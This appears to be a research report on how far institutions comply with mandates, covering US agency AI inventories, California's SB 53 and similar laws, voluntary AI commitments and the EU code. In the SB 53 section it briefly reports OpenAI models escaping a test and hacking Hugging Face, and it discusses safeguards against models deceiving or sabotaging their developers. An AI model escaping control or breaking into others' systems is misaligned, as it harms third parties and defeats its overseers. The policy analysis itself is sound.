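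Agencies again produced most of the required documents. The Department of the Interior's compliance plan (2025) describes an AI governance board and coordinators in each bureau. The National Archives limited waivers to "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review. Even the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates independently of the president, publishes an inventory and cites the memo as one reason.

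The 2025 inventories came out late because OMB moved the deadline from 2 December 2025 to 28 January 2026 after a 43-day government shutdown, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) missed the new deadline, and its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* gives 10 February as the date of first release.

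The combined inventory lists about 3,600 uses of AI, up from 2,133 the year before. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports a larger rise (105%) because it starts from an early 2024 total that OMB later revised upwards. Some of the growth reflects better reporting. NASA's listed uses rose from 18 to 425, mostly because the agency began to include research projects.

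### The April 2026 deadline

By 3 April 2026, agencies had to apply the minimum safeguards to every high-impact system or stop using it. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained staff and a way for people to appeal. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on a survey of 28 agencies and describes the position of 15.

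| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed all the compliance entries for 90 deployed systems; withdrew or retired four others |
| Labor | Said its one high-impact system had every safeguard |
| NASA | One system, with monitoring and independent review unfinished |
| State | Retired one system; no appeal process listed for the other two |
| EPA | Reclassified one system; another did not yet meet every requirement |
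| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact systems |
| General Services Administration | Inventory gave no risk levels |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Had identified no high-impact systems |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | No updated inventory |

Three of the 15 agencies had identified no high-impact systems. Of the other 12, two reported having every safeguard in place for the systems they kept in use. The compliance rate would be much higher if it counted systems instead of agencies, because Veterans Affairs alone has more than half of the government's high-impact uses. Both counts rely on self-reporting by the agencies. NASA told FedScoop that its system had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed two safeguards as incomplete.

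Brookings found much worse results in the 2025 inventories, where more than 85% of deployed high-impact systems lacked some of the required information about safeguards. That figure probably predates most agencies' April revisions. Agencies may also have had safeguards they didn't report, just as they may have completed tasks that were unverified in 2022. But some agencies plainly had not finished the work. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that, ahead of the deadline, none of the FBI's nine high-impact systems had a completed impact assessment.

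DHS posted its update in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that staff had filled in most of the missing entries but changed the status of several systems. The immigration enforcement agency moved a licence plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot" and deleted its safeguard entries, as limited pilots are exempt from the safeguard requirements. The border agency downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the safeguard information it had already published. DHS also retired a system it had used since 2019 to score how likely immigrants were to abscond, so the rule may have removed at least one contentious tool.

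Reclassifying a system as not high-impact raises the compliance rate without making anything safer, because the system is no longer counted. Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the 207 that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 were classed as high-impact in 2025 and 32 (15%) were not, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the system was not the principal basis for a decision. Some of these downgrades may be correct under the new test, and eight other uses were newly classed as high-impact.

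The test for high-impact AI may exclude more systems in future. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Agencies have rarely needed official waivers, which they must make public. The Energy Department had one of the few in use, for a document search tool that it didn't class as high-impact.

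The shutdowns partly excuse DHS, which had been running reduced operations for about seven weeks when the deadline passed. But agencies had known the date for a year, and the March 2024 memo had included similar safeguards.

### Britain's register of algorithms

In February 2024 the British government told its departments they must publish details of certain algorithmic tools on a public register. The rule covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or deal with people directly. Like the American directives, it sets no fine.

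The Guardian reported in November 2024 that no department had registered a tool since the announcement, and that the register held nine records. *Use of AI in Government* (House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, 2025) put the total at 33 in January 2025. The increase around the end of the year followed the press coverage, much as some American agencies had published inventories after the Stanford study.

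Nobody has published a count of the tools that should be on the register, so the 33 records don't give a compliance rate. They probably covered only a small share of those tools. In a 2023 National Audit Office survey, 37% of 87 government bodies said they had already deployed AI, and many more were testing it. In their 2024 inventories, American agencies listed 351 uses that affected rights or safety, but the American government is much larger, and its agencies had been required to publish inventories for three years longer.

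## AI developers under state laws, codes and voluntary commitments

Companies that train the most capable AI models differ from hospitals, courts and federal agencies in ways that affect compliance. There are only a few, so a single company can change the compliance rate by many percentage points. They can easily afford to write whatever document a rule demands. Unlike a county court, they can also respond to a rule they dislike by moving staff or withdrawing a product. And they know much more about their models than any regulator. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI safety law, notes that these companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise.

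California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first state law aimed at catastrophic risks from AI. Leading developers have published the safety frameworks it requires. Nobody seems to have measured how many of them follow those frameworks, but a watchdog group has twice accused OpenAI of failing to do so.

### What SB 53 requires

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, together with its affiliates. The duties below come from the text of the law in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

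| Duty | Who | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review yearly; publish material changes within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments | At or before release |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
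| Send the state summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | All frontier developers; large ones must also run an anonymous channel | Always |

The framework must describe how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its models from theft. A danger is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The definition applies only if the model contributes by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control.

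Under SB 53, each company sets its own danger thresholds and safeguards, and is legally bound by them until it publishes a new version with a justification. Two companies could therefore both comply fully while one took far greater risks than the other.

Fines under SB 53 can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for them. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold. CMS can fine a large hospital about twice as much for a year without proper price files, though a long breach of SB 53 might count as several violations. The clause on fines mentions only large developers, so a smaller developer that doesn't publish its transparency report seems to face no fine under this law.

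The whistleblower rules protect employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a problem outside that job has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of protected employees. This matters for compliance because employees are among the few people who could know that a company had broken its own framework.

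### New York, Illinois and the argument over audits

New York and Illinois have passed laws modelled on California's, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares the three and includes the amendments to New York's law that the governor negotiated when signing it. Those amendments brought the law closer to California's.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
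|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

Many of the main duties in Illinois's law start only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law's audits matter most for measuring compliance. An independent auditor will check whether each large developer follows its own framework, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audits will probably produce the first systematic figures on full compliance by AI developers, although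 each developer hires its own auditor.

Large developers may not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement with Illinois, and the state will also publish a list of those that have filed. A forecaster could use the list as a rough denominator for compliance rates. SB 53 requires no such list. KPMG says only that a few companies may meet the thresholds now and that the number could grow rapidly by 2030.

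KPMG reads all three laws as covering any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly within the state, so a company could not avoid them by moving its head office. To avoid California's law, it would have to stop serving California.

California and New York both considered compulsory audits and dropped them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that California's legislature added an outside assessment requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it from the final text, and that New York removed an audit requirement after fierce opposition. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes New York's decision to negotiations that industry heavily influenced. Most of the industry lobbied against the Illinois bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

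Supporters of the lighter approach have a reasonable case. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A fixed list of tests written in 2025 might well be obsolete by now. But under this approach the state can't easily tell whether a company is following its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but the text of the law supports its criticism, since the state receives reports and can sue without having any duty to inspect. The Carnegie report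 defends the law's "trust but verify" design and still concludes that California must strengthen its ability to evaluate what companies tell it.

### Who published a framework

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. That suggests 100% of the best-known American developers formally complied, though nobody has published the full list of companies that SB 53 covers.

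Most of this can't be credited to the law. All five had already published a safety policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models. Major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, according to the text of SB 53. CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and the ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. As with many treaties, compliance is high partly because the rule demands little. The law is more likely to affect what the frameworks contain and whether companies keep them.

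The Future of Life Institute found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. It rated Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed, with commitments to outside audits, but urged the company to reverse a change made in version 3.0. These gaps are not necessarily breaches, because SB 53 requires a framework to describe the company's approach to thresholds and outside assessment, and a vague description may be enough.

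California has published little about compliance. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from its public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, will publish anonymised annual totals, but only for incidents, so even then nobody will be able to calculate the share of companies that follow their frameworks.

### Accusations against OpenAI

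The first accusation that a developer had violated California's new AI safety law came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that this rating triggered a requirement in the framework for special safeguards against the model deceiving its developer or sabotaging its work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

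OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous tasks, and that the company should have clarified the wording before the release.

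The Midas Project has a stronger case on timing than on the breach itself. Outsiders can't determine what the model was able to do, and a court would first have to decide what an ambiguous sentence meant. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith, but not a failure to follow the framework. So if the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would not be a complete defence.

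In September the group made a second accusation, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments, including one on loss of control, that it had committed to publishing for its new Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This should be easier to check, because it only requires looking for the documents on the website.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it would not confirm or deny any investigation. No fine under SB 53 seems to have become public by early December 2026. CMS issued its first fine under the hospital price rule about 17 months after the rule took effect, so eleven months without a publicly known fine is weak evidence that California will never act.

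In a more serious incident, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law's definitions, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it is on a catastrophic scale. The remaining category requires no injury but covers only models that deceive their own developer in a way that greatly raises the risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore comply fully with the reporting rule without reporting that its models had broken into other companies' computers.

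The hack increased political support for stricter AI rules. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom proposed minimum safety standards, compulsory outside oversight, a cap on AI systems that improve themselves and a state power to shut AI down in an emergency (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Months earlier, CSIS had concluded that shutdown provisions had lost support. If the proposal passes, the measured compliance rate could fall, as it did for hospitals when CMS tightened its price rule.

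### Promises to the White House

Before these laws, governments mostly asked AI companies for promises. In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing of models, protection against theft and public reporting. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the commitments into 30 indicators, each scored 0 or 1, and searched for documents each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

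Companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 (83%), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13%). The standard deviation was 19.5 points.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Seven companies that signed in July 2023 | 69% |
| Eight that signed in September 2023 | 45% |
| Six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body | 74% |
| The ten other companies | 41% |

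A low score can mean that a company broke its promise or kept it but published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so the scores are closer to a minimum estimate of compliance, like the Stanford count of federal agencies' tasks. There is also no measurement from before the companies signed. The study attributes the early signatories' lead to existing practices that already matched the commitments better, which would mean that signing changed little.

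Some high scores mean less than they appear to. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and audio, but eight of the 16 made no image or audio models and mostly received the points automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public safety information with the government.

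Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it. The study's abstract gives an average of 17%, which fits the individual scores. Its results section gives 22.9%, which can't be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none met all three indicators, so the other five could have met at most 10 of the 48 possible, or 21%. Secrecy about security is partly justified, though, so public documents are a less reliable guide to practice on this commitment than on any other.

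At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted published policies from 12 of the 20 (60%). When NIH asked but did not require researchers to deposit their papers, they deposited 3.8%, though NIH was asking everyone it funded, while the companies had chosen to sign.

The US federal government still relies on voluntary commitments for checks on models before release. CSIS reports that a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to early testing by a federal AI centre, as Anthropic and OpenAI already had. These agreements show that the companies are willing to be tested, but do not oblige them to delay a release if the results are bad.

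### The EU code of practice

The European code of practice is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act, which has imposed duties on them since 2 August 2025. A provider can show that it meets these duties by signing and following the code, or it can decline to sign and prove compliance another way. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

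More than two dozen companies signed the European code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Five of the seven companies that first signed the White House commitments signed the European code that summer.

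The list of signatories is a poor measure of compliance with the Act. Many signatories were small firms with no model near the frontier, and Meta was still bound by the Act after refusing to sign. Companies also benefited from signing, because the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories kept to the code, which spares them from devising their own proof of compliance.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, that is up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. The EU rules also cover more models and a wider range of harms than any American state law, as CSIS notes, so full compliance should be harder. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, which is too short to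 judge by, given how slowly it has pursued member states.

### New York City's hiring algorithms

Unlike the laws above, which apply to a few wealthy, specialized companies, New York City's Local Law 144 applies to any employer that uses certain software to choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion in the city. Since 5 July 2023, these employers have had to commission an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

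For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit summaries and notices to candidates. They found audit summaries from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

But an employer that hasn't posted an audit isn't necessarily breaking the law. Some of the 391 employers may not use hiring software. Others use it but can argue that the law doesn't cover them, because the city's rules apply only when the software's score outweighs every other criterion, is the sole basis for a decision or overrules a human. Each employer decides whether its software meets this test and doesn't have to publish its reasoning. Wright and colleagues call this situation, in which outsiders can't tell a firm that is breaking the law from one that is exempt, "null compliance". Federal agencies had the same freedom when they decided that an AI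 system wasn't the principal basis for a decision. So 4.6% is the share of employers that posted an audit, and the compliance rate could be much higher.

The city had little evidence of its own because it relied mainly on complaints, and applicants rarely know that software has rejected them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, reported that the city's enforcement department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

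## What predicts uneven uptake

The eight cases contain fourteen rules with measured uptake. By the latest count, eight of the rules had probably reached more than 80% of the institutions or documents they covered. The other six ranged from about 11% to somewhere between 70% and 78%.

Where nobody measured compliance on the deadline, the on-time column gives the count taken closest to it. The column on checking covers only what the compliance rate counts, so a rule can be rated easy to check because the required document is easy to find, even if it is hard to tell whether the institution follows the rule in practice.

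| Rule, and what the rate counts | On-time rate | After about two years | Latest rate | Sanction | Who bears it | Can an outsider check? | Did the centre hold its course? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hospitals: basic electronic record | 76% (2014) | 88% (2016) | 98% (2018) | Smaller payment rises, after years of incentives | Hospital | Hard | Yes |
| US hospitals: full price files | 27% (early 2021) | 54% (early 2023) | 49% (Sept 2026, different checker) | Fines, rarely used | Hospital | Partly | Tightened twice |
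| NIH-funded papers: in the archive | 49% (end of 2008) | 70% (end of 2009) | 82% (April 2014) | Delayed grants, from 2013 | Researcher, university | Easy | Tightened in 2025 |
| 20 British universities: trial results on the EU register | Unknown | 51% (Oct 2018) | 93% (June 2021) | Threat of a hearing, from 2019 | University leaders | Easy | Yes |
| Trials under American law: results posted | Unknown | Unknown | 70–78% (2025–26) | Daily fines, none by Oct 2025 | Sponsor | Partly | Yes |
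| Chinese courts: cases online | 39% (2014 cases) | 48% (2016 cases) | About 11% (2023) | None nationally | Nobody | Partly | No, reversed from 2021 |
| US states: drinking age of 21 | Most states | 100% (July 1988) | 100% | Loss of 5–10% of highway money | State road budgets | Easy | Yes |
| US states: REAL ID | 0% (May 2008) | Unknown | 100% (Sept 2020) | Federal agencies refuse licences | Residents | Hard | Postponed repeatedly |
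| US states: SORNA registers | 0% (July 2009) | Unknown | 36% (2024) | Loss of 10% of one grant | Police and court budgets | Partly | Yes |
| EU states: NIS2 law passed | At most 15% | At most 85% (July 2026) | At most 85% | Court fines, rarely paid | National budget | Easy | Mostly |
| EU states: AI regulators named | At most 22% | Unknown (due Aug 2027) | 37% (July 2026) | Court action, none known | National budget | Partly | Postponed related rules |
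| 35 large US agencies: AI compliance plan | 63% (Sept 2024) | Unknown (rule replaced) | 86% (Oct 2024) | None | Nobody | Easy | Replaced in 2025 |
| 12 US agencies: safeguards on high-impact AI | 17% (April 2026) | Unknown (due 2028) | 17% | Must switch the system off | Agency | Hard | Narrowed in 2025 |
| 5 best-known American AI developers: safety framework | 100% (Jan 2026) | Unknown (due 2028) | 100% (summer 2026) | Fines, none known | Company | Easy | Yes, so far |

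### Money and penalties

Funding relative to cost explains a good deal about electronic records, where adoption sped up once the government paid much of the bill. It also fits California's noncompliance with SORNA, since complying would probably have cost the state far more than the grant money it stood to lose. But REAL ID was also expensive for the states, and all 50 complied. The British universities got no extra money and still cleared most of their backlog.

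The size of a penalty on paper is a poor predictor of compliance, because an institution deciding whether to comply would multiply the penalty by the chance of having to pay it. CMS fined only about 1% of the hospitals thought to be breaking the price rule, so a 200-bed hospital facing $730,000 for a year's breach had an expected cost of roughly $7,000, or less if it planned to fix its files as soon as it received a warning. NIH only delayed the next grant payment, but it did so almost automatically, and compliance rose soon after the delays began.

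American trial sponsors don't fit this reasoning well. Their expected fine was close to zero, whatever the legal maximum, yet most trials now have reported results. Pressure from journals, staff hired to handle reporting, and fear of embarrassment may explain why.

Penalties that fall on voters look powerful, but the table has only one example, REAL ID. The best evidence is that states complied roughly ten times as fast once residents feared being turned away at airports. Such penalties are also hard for the central government to impose. Congress passed the Act in 2005, and in 2026 TSA was still letting people with ordinary licences fly if they paid $45. A regulator may keep postponing a penalty that punishes the public, which perhaps explains why REAL ID took twelve years and the drinking age took less than two.

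### Publicity and checking

Public naming worked on the British universities but failed almost everywhere else it was the main pressure. The SMART Office publishes which states fall short on SORNA, yet the number of qualifying states has barely moved. Campaigners have published critical reports on hospital prices for years, and half of hospitals still fail the campaigners' test. The British universities differed because a parliamentary committee had told their leaders to explain themselves in person, and because they could comply by completing paperwork that took little effort. The same universities largely ignored the American registry, which the committee's letter did not mention.

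In the table, ease of checking matches uptake most closely. All six rules that outsiders could easily check reached more than 80% uptake, using the upper figure for NIS2. Of the other eight, only electronic records and REAL ID did. If ease of checking were unrelated to uptake, all six would exceed 80% about 1% of the time.

There are reasons to discount this. A rule that is easy to check usually requires only a single document, which is also easy to produce. The rates for NIS2 and for developers' frameworks, for example, measure only whether a text exists. Two of the low rates are for rules less than two years old, and may yet rise. Anyone sorting these rules into "easy" and "partly" also already knows the compliance rates, which could bias the sorting.

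The EU offers a cleaner comparison because the same Commission oversees the same member states under both rules. The Commission can immediately see when a state has not passed its NIS2 law, but it has to judge whether a state's AI regulator has the right powers. States have been slower to adopt the AI rule so far, though the weaker threat of fines may also have contributed.

Hard checking also inflates the reported rate. REAL ID's 100%, for example, included California years before the state agreed to share its licence data.

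### Staff, opposition and a changing centre

Institutions' size and staffing predict how early they comply better than whether they eventually comply. Small American hospitals lagged behind large ones on electronic records in 2010, but almost all had certified systems by 2024. Sponsors that ran few European drug trials reported a much smaller share of their results than sponsors that ran many. Small federal agencies were much less likely than large ones to publish their own AI compliance plans, although many could rely on a parent department's plan.

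Institutions with more resources do not always comply more. Native American tribes implemented SORNA far more often than states did, helped by free software, even though many tribes started with nothing. In Henan, courts in richer counties published no more judgments than courts in poorer ones.

Political opposition delayed REAL ID but did not stop it. Opposition to SORNA lasted longer, partly because state courts ruled against parts of it and partly because many states disagreed with how it classified offenders. Hospitals sued over the price rule and lost, but some still had a commercial motive to disclose as little as possible.

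Changes at the centre affect uptake mainly when the central authority reverses a rule rather than postponing it. The share of Chinese court judgments posted online was still rising when the Supreme People's Court reversed its policy. DHS repeatedly postponed REAL ID, but every state eventually met it. A stable rule doesn't guarantee compliance either. The federal standard for sex-offender registers has been in place since 2006, and only 18 states have met it.

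### Seventy approvals

A mandate can also fail because too many people have to agree. Pressman and Wildavsky (1984), in *Implementation*, a book first published in 1973, studied a federal programme to create jobs in Oakland, California, and tried to explain why so little had come of it. They counted 70 separate approvals that the programme needed. If each has probability p and the approvals are independent, the chance of getting all n of them is p multiplied by itself n times:

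P = pⁿ

If a programme needs 70 approvals and each has a 95% chance of being granted, the chance of getting them all is about 3%. The cumulative chance falls below half at the fourteenth approval. Even if each approval is 99% likely, the chance of getting all 70 is only 49%. On this reasoning, it is puzzling that any federal programme succeeds.

The political scientist Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that approvals are not independent and that officials can ask again after a refusal. They can also bundle several approvals into one negotiation, or win over a few important players early so that others follow.

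| Assumption | Chance of getting all the approvals |
|---|---|
| 70 approvals at 95%, one attempt each | 3% |
| Each refusal can go back once, with a 95% chance | 84% |
| Each refusal can go back once, with a 50% chance | 17% |
| The 70 approvals become 10 packages at 95% each | 60% |
| The first 10 are at 95%, and the other 60 rise to 99.9% | 56% |

The formula can give almost any answer, depending on what it assumes about the second attempt. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, tested the original model's sensitivity and concluded that its "proof" depended on its assumptions and computations, and that its probabilities had no empirical basis. Nobody had counted how often officials in such programmes refuse. The formula still helps explain why long chains are fragile, but it can't be used to forecast.

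In the cases here, the need for approvals seems to have delayed compliance more often than it prevented it. Few EU states passed their NIS2 laws on time, but most had probably passed them 21 months later. Bowen would expect this, since a government whose bill misses one session can bring it back in the next. Ireland was early with its AI regulators and late with NIS2, which also fits, since only NIS2 needed a full bill.

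Some refusals are final, though. When Ohio's supreme court ruled that the state could not apply its SORNA law to earlier offenders, officials had no other body to ask. Repeated attempts help much more with a reluctant parliament than with a constitutional court.

A centre can also require approval for non-compliance. Under Henan's automatic upload software, for example, a judge needed a senior colleague's agreement to withhold a judgment. NIH did something similar when its system began holding up grants until researchers accounted for each paper. Doing nothing had been the easiest way to break both rules, but after these changes breaking them took effort.

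### Can't comply or won't comply?

Scholars of treaties have argued about similar questions for decades. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally keep their agreements. They argue that governments rarely recalculate the costs and benefits of a rule once they have accepted it, because decisions take time and staff. They add that officials follow rules by habit, and that an official who proposes an open breach has to persuade everybody else.

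They therefore attribute most shortfalls to ambiguous treaties, limited capacity or the time that change takes. As lawyers, they treat these as defences that a state can raise in good faith. They also think a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance overall, so occasional breaches need not be a concern.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is high but point out that states can choose to sign treaties that are easy to comply with. They compare this to a school-board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals, and at fifteen in a district that hasn't. Both districts' orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras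 in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

The equivalent of a difficult piece is a "deep" agreement, one that requires states to depart far from what they would otherwise have done. In one model of such agreements, two countries each start with a 100% tariff. As the agreed cut gets bigger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so a deeper treaty needs the threat of a longer punishment to hold. A 5% cut needs the threat of two periods of retaliation, and even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact numbers depend on the assumed payoffs, but deeper agreements would need more enforcement under any similar payoffs.

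Downs and colleagues suggest roughly measuring an agreement's depth by comparing what it requires with the status quo when it was signed. A mandate's depth can be measured the same way, by counting the institutions that already did what the rule required.

| Rule | Already doing it | Later uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| State sex-offender registers under the 1994 Wetterling Act | 26 of 50 | 50 of 50 in two years |
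| Drinking age of 21 | Nearly half of 50 | 50 of 50 in four years |
| Basic electronic records | 9% of hospitals | 98% in ten years |
| Court judgments online | 7.5% of 2013 cases | 48% of 2016 cases |
| SORNA standard | None by the 2009 deadline | 18 of 50 after 15 years |

Everyone adopted the shallow rules quickly. Of the three deep rules, only electronic records came close to universal adoption, and that rule was backed by about $22 billion for hospitals, followed by payment cuts. This is what Downs and colleagues would predict, but six rules are a very small test, and starting position is an imperfect measure of difficulty. For example, a state that had no law matching SORNA in 2009 might have found one easy to write.

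Chayes and Chayes's account can explain some increases in compliance that the enforcement account can't. A larger share of federal agencies published their AI plans in 2024 than under the 2020 order, with no new penalty, after a memo clarified who had to act. PRA, which wants tougher enforcement of hospital price rules, also attributes much of the 2026 improvement to clearer specifications.

Their account is weaker where institutions benefit from not complying. Hospitals with more competitors were less likely to post their prices, which neither ambiguity nor lack of staff would explain. Ambiguity can also give institutions room to interpret rules in their own favour. Chayes and Chayes describe how the Reagan administration kept its missile-defence tests within a treaty by setting up a legal unit to review each one against detailed internal rules. The rules were classified, so Soviet lawyers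 could not check them. Chayes and Chayes think American officials applied the rules conscientiously, but doubt that the United States would have accepted the same arrangement from the Soviet Union. US agencies that decide for themselves whether an AI system is "high-impact" are in a similar position, and so was OpenAI when it interpreted its own framework.

Lack of capacity and unclear rules seem to explain most of the lateness among small hospitals, small agencies and EU states. Weak enforcement better explains the cases where uptake stalled for years, such as SORNA and the hospital price rules. These causes need different remedies, so a central authority that misreads the cause will waste effort. Free software helped tribes build registers, but it would not have persuaded a state that objected to registering juveniles.

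### Copying, coercion and paper compliance

In 1983, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell proposed three pressures that make organisations more alike. Organisations may copy others when they are unsure what to do, or absorb the norms of the professionals they hire. They may also be coerced by the state or by bodies whose money they need, which is the pressure mandates rely on.

In the same year, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker published evidence on coercion from American cities that adopted civil-service hiring rules between 1880 and 1935. Cities adopted the rules quickly where the state required them and gradually elsewhere. The early voluntary adopters had circumstances that gave them a reason to want the reform, but later a city's characteristics no longer predicted whether it would adopt, as if the reform had become normal for a city.

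Tolbert and Zucker's contrast between required and voluntary adoption fits NIH well, since the share of papers deposited rose from 3.8% under a request to about half in the first year of the requirement. It fits SORNA badly, likely in part because American cities have far less legal protection against their own state than states have against Congress. The cities Tolbert and Zucker studied were therefore less autonomous than most of the institutions in the table, so predictions based on their fast uptake would probably be too optimistic.

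Later research is less favourable to coercion. *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage* (Heugens and Lander, 2007), a meta-analysis of quantitative studies of these theories, found strong support for copying as a cause of similarity between organisations, but only mixed support for coercion and professional norms. The pooled studies measured how alike organisations were, and some counted dependence on a funder as coercion, so the result does not mean that mandates fail. The latest rates in the table are also mixed, ranging from about 11% to 100%.

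Institutions may also copy one another. Hospitals were more likely to post prices if their neighbours did, and safety frameworks were common among AI developers before any state required them. But copying could reduce compliance if hospitals that see their neighbours ignoring a rule decide they can ignore it too.

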